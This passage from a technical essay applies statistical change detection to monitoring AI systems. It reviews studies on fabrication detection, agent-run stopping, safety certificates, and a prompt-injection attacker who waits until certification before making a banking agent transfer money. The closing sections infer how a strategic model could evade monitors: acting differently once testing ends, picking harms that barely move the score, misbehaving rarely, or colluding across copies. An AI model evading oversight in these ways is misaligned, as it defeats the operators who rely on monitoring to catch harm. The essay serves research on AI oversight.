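$$\mathbb{E}_\infty\big[e^{\omega Y}\big] = 1 .$$

Then $e^{\omega Y}$ is a fair bet while the text is faithful, just as the likelihood ratio was on honest days. Once the model starts fabricating, the logarithm of the stake grows on average by $I=\omega\,\mathbb{E}_0[Y]$ per token, so the delay is roughly $\log\gamma/I$. Itkin proves that $I$ can't exceed the KL divergence and equals it only if the score is a linear function of the true log-likelihood ratio. For the learned score, $I$ is 0.78 instead of 3.5, which predicts a delay of 5.9 tokens. The actual delay is about twice as long, partly because neighbouring scores are strongly correlated. Recalibrating the network's confidence can't help,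 because multiplying $Y$ by a constant divides $\omega$ by the same constant and leaves $I$ unchanged.

If false alarms are reduced to one per 10,000 tokens, or about one in 83 answers, the same formula gives a delay of nearly 12 tokens, which is longer than the average invented passage of about 11 tokens.

Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting*, monitor whole documents and don't fix the score in advance. Before each new document $X_t$ arrives, a program studies the earlier ones, guesses what may have changed, and picks a function $f_t$ that should be larger after that change. The monitor compares its value on the new document with its average over $m$ calibration documents $C_1,\dots,C_m$ from before the change:

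$$M_t = (1+M_{t-1})\left(1+\lambda\Big[f_t(X_t)-\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^m f_t(C_i)\Big]\right).$$

This is an approximate e-detector. If nothing has changed, the bracket averages close to zero however the program picks $f_t$, as long as it doesn't use the calibration documents. The number $\lambda$ is small enough to keep the stake positive, and the alarm comes when $M_t$ reaches $\gamma$.

In one version, a language model proposes yes-or-no questions about the documents. When Zhou and colleagues raised the share of restaurant reviews that mention ambiance from 52% to 88%, this version learned a question about whether a review mentioned ambiance and detected the change faster than the other practical monitors. They also tested the monitors on clinical notes drafted by an AI scribe at a university hospital in the 60 days before and after a known model update. The adaptive monitors detected the update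 substantially faster than monitors with a fixed score. The learned questions also helped explain the update by showing that doctors less often had to restructure the drafts or cut unnecessary text afterward.

The guarantee on the average run length becomes exact only as the calibration set grows very large, although 30 documents were enough in the experiments. Relying on so few would be risky when false alarms must be very rare. An average of 30 values typically differs from the true mean by 18% of a standard deviation, and much smaller errors in the baseline made false alarms far more frequent in the coin example.

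*E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2026) monitors AI agents, programs that carry out a task in many steps. A second model, the verifier, scores every step. From past runs, the monitor estimates how many times more probable the scores so far would be in a run that fails than in one that succeeds. It stops the run when this ratio passes a limit. Sadhuka and colleagues set the limit using the highest ratio reached in each successful calibration run. This controls the chance of ever stopping a run that would have succeeded, however long the run is. To keep that chance below 5% with 95% confidence, the monitor needs at least 59 successful calibration runs.

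On one of the six datasets, stopping runs early kept up to 90% of an agent's accuracy while using 80% of the tokens. The test has no change time, since it treats each run as a success or a failure from the start. The salami slicer game likewise treats a thief as a thief from the start.

None of these three studies tested changes chosen by a strategic agent. The invented passages were ordinary mistakes, and the AI agents failed at some tasks. Zhou and colleagues either altered the mix of documents themselves or used a software update. The reported delays are therefore for changes that nobody was trying to hide.

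### An attacker who waits for the certificate

In *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries*, Singh (2026) does study a strategic adversary, but it is an outside attacker rather than the AI system itself. The attacker can alter what the system reads, for example by planting instructions in a tool's response. In the main experiments, an AI agent handles simulated bank accounts, and the planted text tells it to send money to the attacker or change a password. Singh counts a violation only if the final state of the account shows that the agent followed the instruction.

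An evaluator watches the agent and issues a certificate once the evidence of safety is strong enough. After that, nobody inspects the agent's work. In one experiment, the evaluator compares a violation rate of 2% with one of 30%. Each clean task multiplies the evidence for the lower rate by $0.98/0.70 = 1.4$, and the evaluator requires odds of 20 to 1. Nine clean tasks in a row are enough, because $1.4^9$ is about 20.7.

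The attacker does nothing until the certificate arrives and then attacks every task. Let $v$ be the chance that an attacked task ends in a violation, $n$ the number of tasks, and $S_0$ the task at which an unattacked system gets its certificate. The expected number of violations after certification is

$$v\,\mathbb{E}\big[(n-S_0)^+\big].$$

Before the certificate, the evaluator's data have exactly the same distribution as data from an unattacked system, so no evaluator can tell the two apart, even one that adapts its tests or chooses them at random.

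A stricter test delays the certificate, but if the certificate then permits a fixed number of tasks $H$, the delay doesn't help. Suppose that the evaluator must certify unattacked systems with probability at least $1-\beta$, and that violations normally occur at rate $p$. The attacker can then add at least

$$H\,(v-p)\,(1-\beta)$$

violations. If attacks succeed half the time, violations never occur otherwise, and 95% of unattacked systems get certificates, that is 475 violations in 1,000 tasks.

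Singh also proves that if the evaluator uses a likelihood-ratio test like the one above, no attack does better than waiting for the certificate, even one that reacts to every result. Attacking early can only delay the certificate, and the waiting attacker already attacks at full strength afterwards. This stronger result requires that an attack on one task does not affect later tasks and that the attacker can attack any number of times.

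The attacker may be able to tell that the assessment is over without seeing the certificate. In another experiment, the language model gpt-5.6-luna played the attacker and received only a noisy sign before each task. The sign read "review" with probability 0.8 during the assessment and 0.2 afterwards. The KL divergence between the two distributions is about 0.83 nats per sign, so a few signs are enough to reveal the change. The attacker faces the same problem as the target trying to guess when a radar has noticed it. The attacker's estimated probability that the assessment was over averaged 0.16 on the task that earned the certificate and 0.59 two tasks later.

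Attackers with these signs caused 2.07 violations per run, compared with 1.41 for attackers who saw meaningless coin tosses. The size of the gain is uncertain because some results were missing. If the missing results are filled in the way least favourable to the informed attackers, the difference shrinks from 0.67 to 0.28, and its 95% interval includes zero.

### Watching after the certificate

Singh's remedy is to keep watching and to shut the system down permanently at an alarm. Let $p_0$ be the highest violation rate that the monitor regards as normal, and let $K_t$ be the number of violations in the first $t$ tasks. For any higher rate $r$, the likelihood ratio is

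$$L_t(r)=\left(\frac{r}{p_0}\right)^{K_t}\left(\frac{1-r}{1-p_0}\right)^{t-K_t}.$$

The monitor averages this ratio over $H$ evenly spaced values of $r$ between $p_0$ and 1, where $H$ is now the number of tasks it will watch. It stops the system when the average reaches $1/\alpha$. If the true rate never exceeds $p_0$, the chance that it ever stops the system is at most $\alpha$.

The limit on harm holds for every attacker, including one who sees the statistic and adapts to it. Until the alarm, the average is below $1/\alpha$, so each of the $H$ ratios is below $H/\alpha$. One of the values of $r$ lies close to the observed rate $K_t/t$. For that value, $\log L_t(r)$ is nearly $t$ times the KL divergence between a coin with the observed rate and one with rate $p_0$. That divergence is at least $2(K_t/t-p_0)^2$, so the observed rate can't be far above $p_0$ for long without an alarm. The task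 that triggers the alarm adds at most one more violation. If $T$ is the last task completed, then

$$K_T-p_0T\;\le\;\sqrt{\frac H2\left(\log\frac H\alpha+\frac{1-p_0}{4p_0}\right)}+1$$

for any $H$ of at least 8. This limits the actual count in every run as well as its average. Apart from the logarithm, the excess grows like $\sqrt H$, much as a covert thief's total grows like $\sqrt\gamma$.

A monitor that compares $p_0$ with only one higher rate has no such protection. If it compares 5% with 50%, its statistic drifts away from the alarm threshold when an attacker causes violations on fewer than about 22% of tasks, and the expected excess can then grow in proportion to $H$. The city has the same problem when it builds its CUSUM to detect 200-dollar thefts and the thief takes 16 dollars.

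The general bound is useful only over many tasks. For $p_0=\alpha=5\%$ and 1,000 tasks, it allows about 87 violations above the normal rate, while an unmonitored attacker with a 50% success rate could expect 450. For eight tasks it allows 7.3, which rules out almost nothing.

Singh first tested both monitors by replaying recorded runs of the banking agent. The four-task runs continued under attack after a certificate, and the eight-task runs came from the experiment with noisy signs. A later live test used 24 tasks and an attacker who knew the monitor's rule and saw its current statistic. The table shows the average number of violations per run.

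| Test | No monitor | One alternative rate | Average over many rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay, 4 tasks | 2.00 | 1.56 | 1.56 |
| Replay, 8 tasks | 1.72 | 1.54 | 1.58 |
| Live, 24 tasks | 12.00 | 4.71 | 3.81 |

Both monitors do poorly over four and eight tasks because a single violation can't trigger the alarm. At these settings, a first violation raises the evidence to at most 10 or 10.5 to 1, and the alarm requires 20 to 1. By the second violation, few tasks remain to protect. Singh concludes that over short horizons operators can't rely on statistical monitoring alone and also need to restrict access and verify actions at run time.

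The live result is better than the bound guarantees. For 24 tasks, the bound allows about 12.4 violations above the normal rate, more than the 10.8 expected with no monitor at all. The averaging monitor shut down 45 of the 48 attacked runs and none of the 48 unattacked ones. But the agent completed only 12.2 tasks per run instead of 24. At one violation for every two tasks, the lost work accounts for about 5.9 of the 8.2 violations avoided. The attacker also didn't use the best strategy, which Singh calculates would have achieved about 5.6 violations instead of 3.8.

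### When the model itself is the agent

Singh's lower bound assumes only that the attacker can leave the evaluator's data unchanged until the certificate is issued and can cause violations afterwards. By inference, the bound also covers a model that chooses to misbehave, provided it can tell when inspection has ended.

Singh notes that language models can tell tests from real use in at least some settings, citing *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* by Needham and colleagues (2025). Models that notice a test don't necessarily exploit it, and Singh also cites experiments in which models' stated awareness had only a limited effect on their behaviour.

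A stable baseline is hard to find even without a strategic agent. Xie expects prompts, users and retrieved documents to change during normal use. In one of Singh's robot simulations, the robots came too close to each other in 9 of 40 calibration episodes but in only 1 of 32 attack-free episodes in a later campaign, although the recorded model and settings had not changed. If a monitor kept the first rate as its baseline, an attacker could cause about 19 extra violations per 100 episodes before the monitor counted them as evidence.

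*Certified Adaptive Refresh* (Dubey and Huo, 2026) handles planned changes by certifying each new version of a question-answering service separately. The service returns a set of possible answers, and a miss occurs when the set leaves out the right one. After choosing a new version, the operator draws fresh questions, uses them to set the service's threshold, and calculates an upper limit on its miss rate. The operator then runs a single bet that the miss rate exceeds the current limit, continuing it across all versions without a reset.

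In the replays, the alarm came within 5,000 queries in all 210 runs with a harmful shift and in none of the 222 runs with a harmless shift or no shift. The fresh questions mattered, since a weaker model that replaced a stronger one missed 16.4% of answers with the old model's threshold and 9.9% with its own.

The method needs someone to supply the correct answers, and a strategic model could exploit the gap between the target miss rate and the certified limit. With 100 calibration questions and a target miss rate of 10%, the certified limit is 17.5%. This implies that a model could raise its miss rate from 10% to 17% without, on average, producing any evidence against itself.

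A model that behaves well in tests and badly in live use invalidates a certificate based on the tests, but the difference could help a monitor that keeps running after deployment. If the monitor's baseline comes from the tests, the change occurs on the first day of deployment, and a CUSUM should detect it with the usual delay. But live prompts also differ from test prompts, so an operator who sees a gap on the first day may blame the prompts and recalibrate, which removes the evidence. If the baseline comes from live data, it already includes the bad behaviour and the monitor detects no change, as with a collector who steals from the first day. These are inferences from detection theory, since none of the monitoring studies described above tested such a model.

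The score must also change when the model does harm. Sadhuka and colleagues note that if the verifier's scores have the same distribution in successful and failed runs, no test based on them can beat guessing. Itkin's learned score captured less than a quarter of the estimated divergence, though the mistakes it scored were not chosen to evade it. A model that can choose among harmful acts could pick those that change the score least. We can infer that the detection delay then has no upper limit. The problem is worse if the score depends on the model's own account of its work, because the model then supplies the evidence used to judge it. Singh's check of the final account balance avoids that problem, but many harmful acts leave no such simple trace.

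A harmful change also doesn't have to last. Itkin's invented passages usually ended before a strict monitor could have reacted, and a strategic model could choose when to stop. It could also misbehave so rarely that its violation rate stayed normal. With $p_0$ at 5%, a model that does harm on 1% of its tasks causes about ten violations in 1,000 tasks, and the monitor treats that as better than normal even if the violations are stolen passwords rather than typing errors. A single irreversible act takes even less time, and Singh writes that detecting such an act afterward can't replace a trusted constraint on the act itself.

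An operator may run thousands of copies of one model, and pooling their scores should speed up detection if they all change together. But the copies share the same weights and often the same instructions and updates, so their ordinary errors are likely to be correlated. If the scores of 100 copies have a pairwise correlation of 0.1, they are only as useful for detecting a common shift as about nine independent copies. A monitor that assumed independence would also underestimate the standard deviation of the total score by a factor of 3.3. A Shewhart limit meant to give one false alarm in 1,000 observations would then give about one in six.

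Copies could also divide harmful work among themselves, so that each one's own monitor sees very little. A monitor that pooled data from all the copies would be harder to evade, although attackers who flood a target from many hijacked homes can still hide an amount of traffic from a pooled monitor that grows with the square root of the number of homes. Using copies to check one another is riskier, because the rules for dishonest sensors work only if enough honest ones remain. That is a reasonable hope for five clerks whom the city hired separately, but if one copy of a model would cover up a harmful act, the others probably would too.
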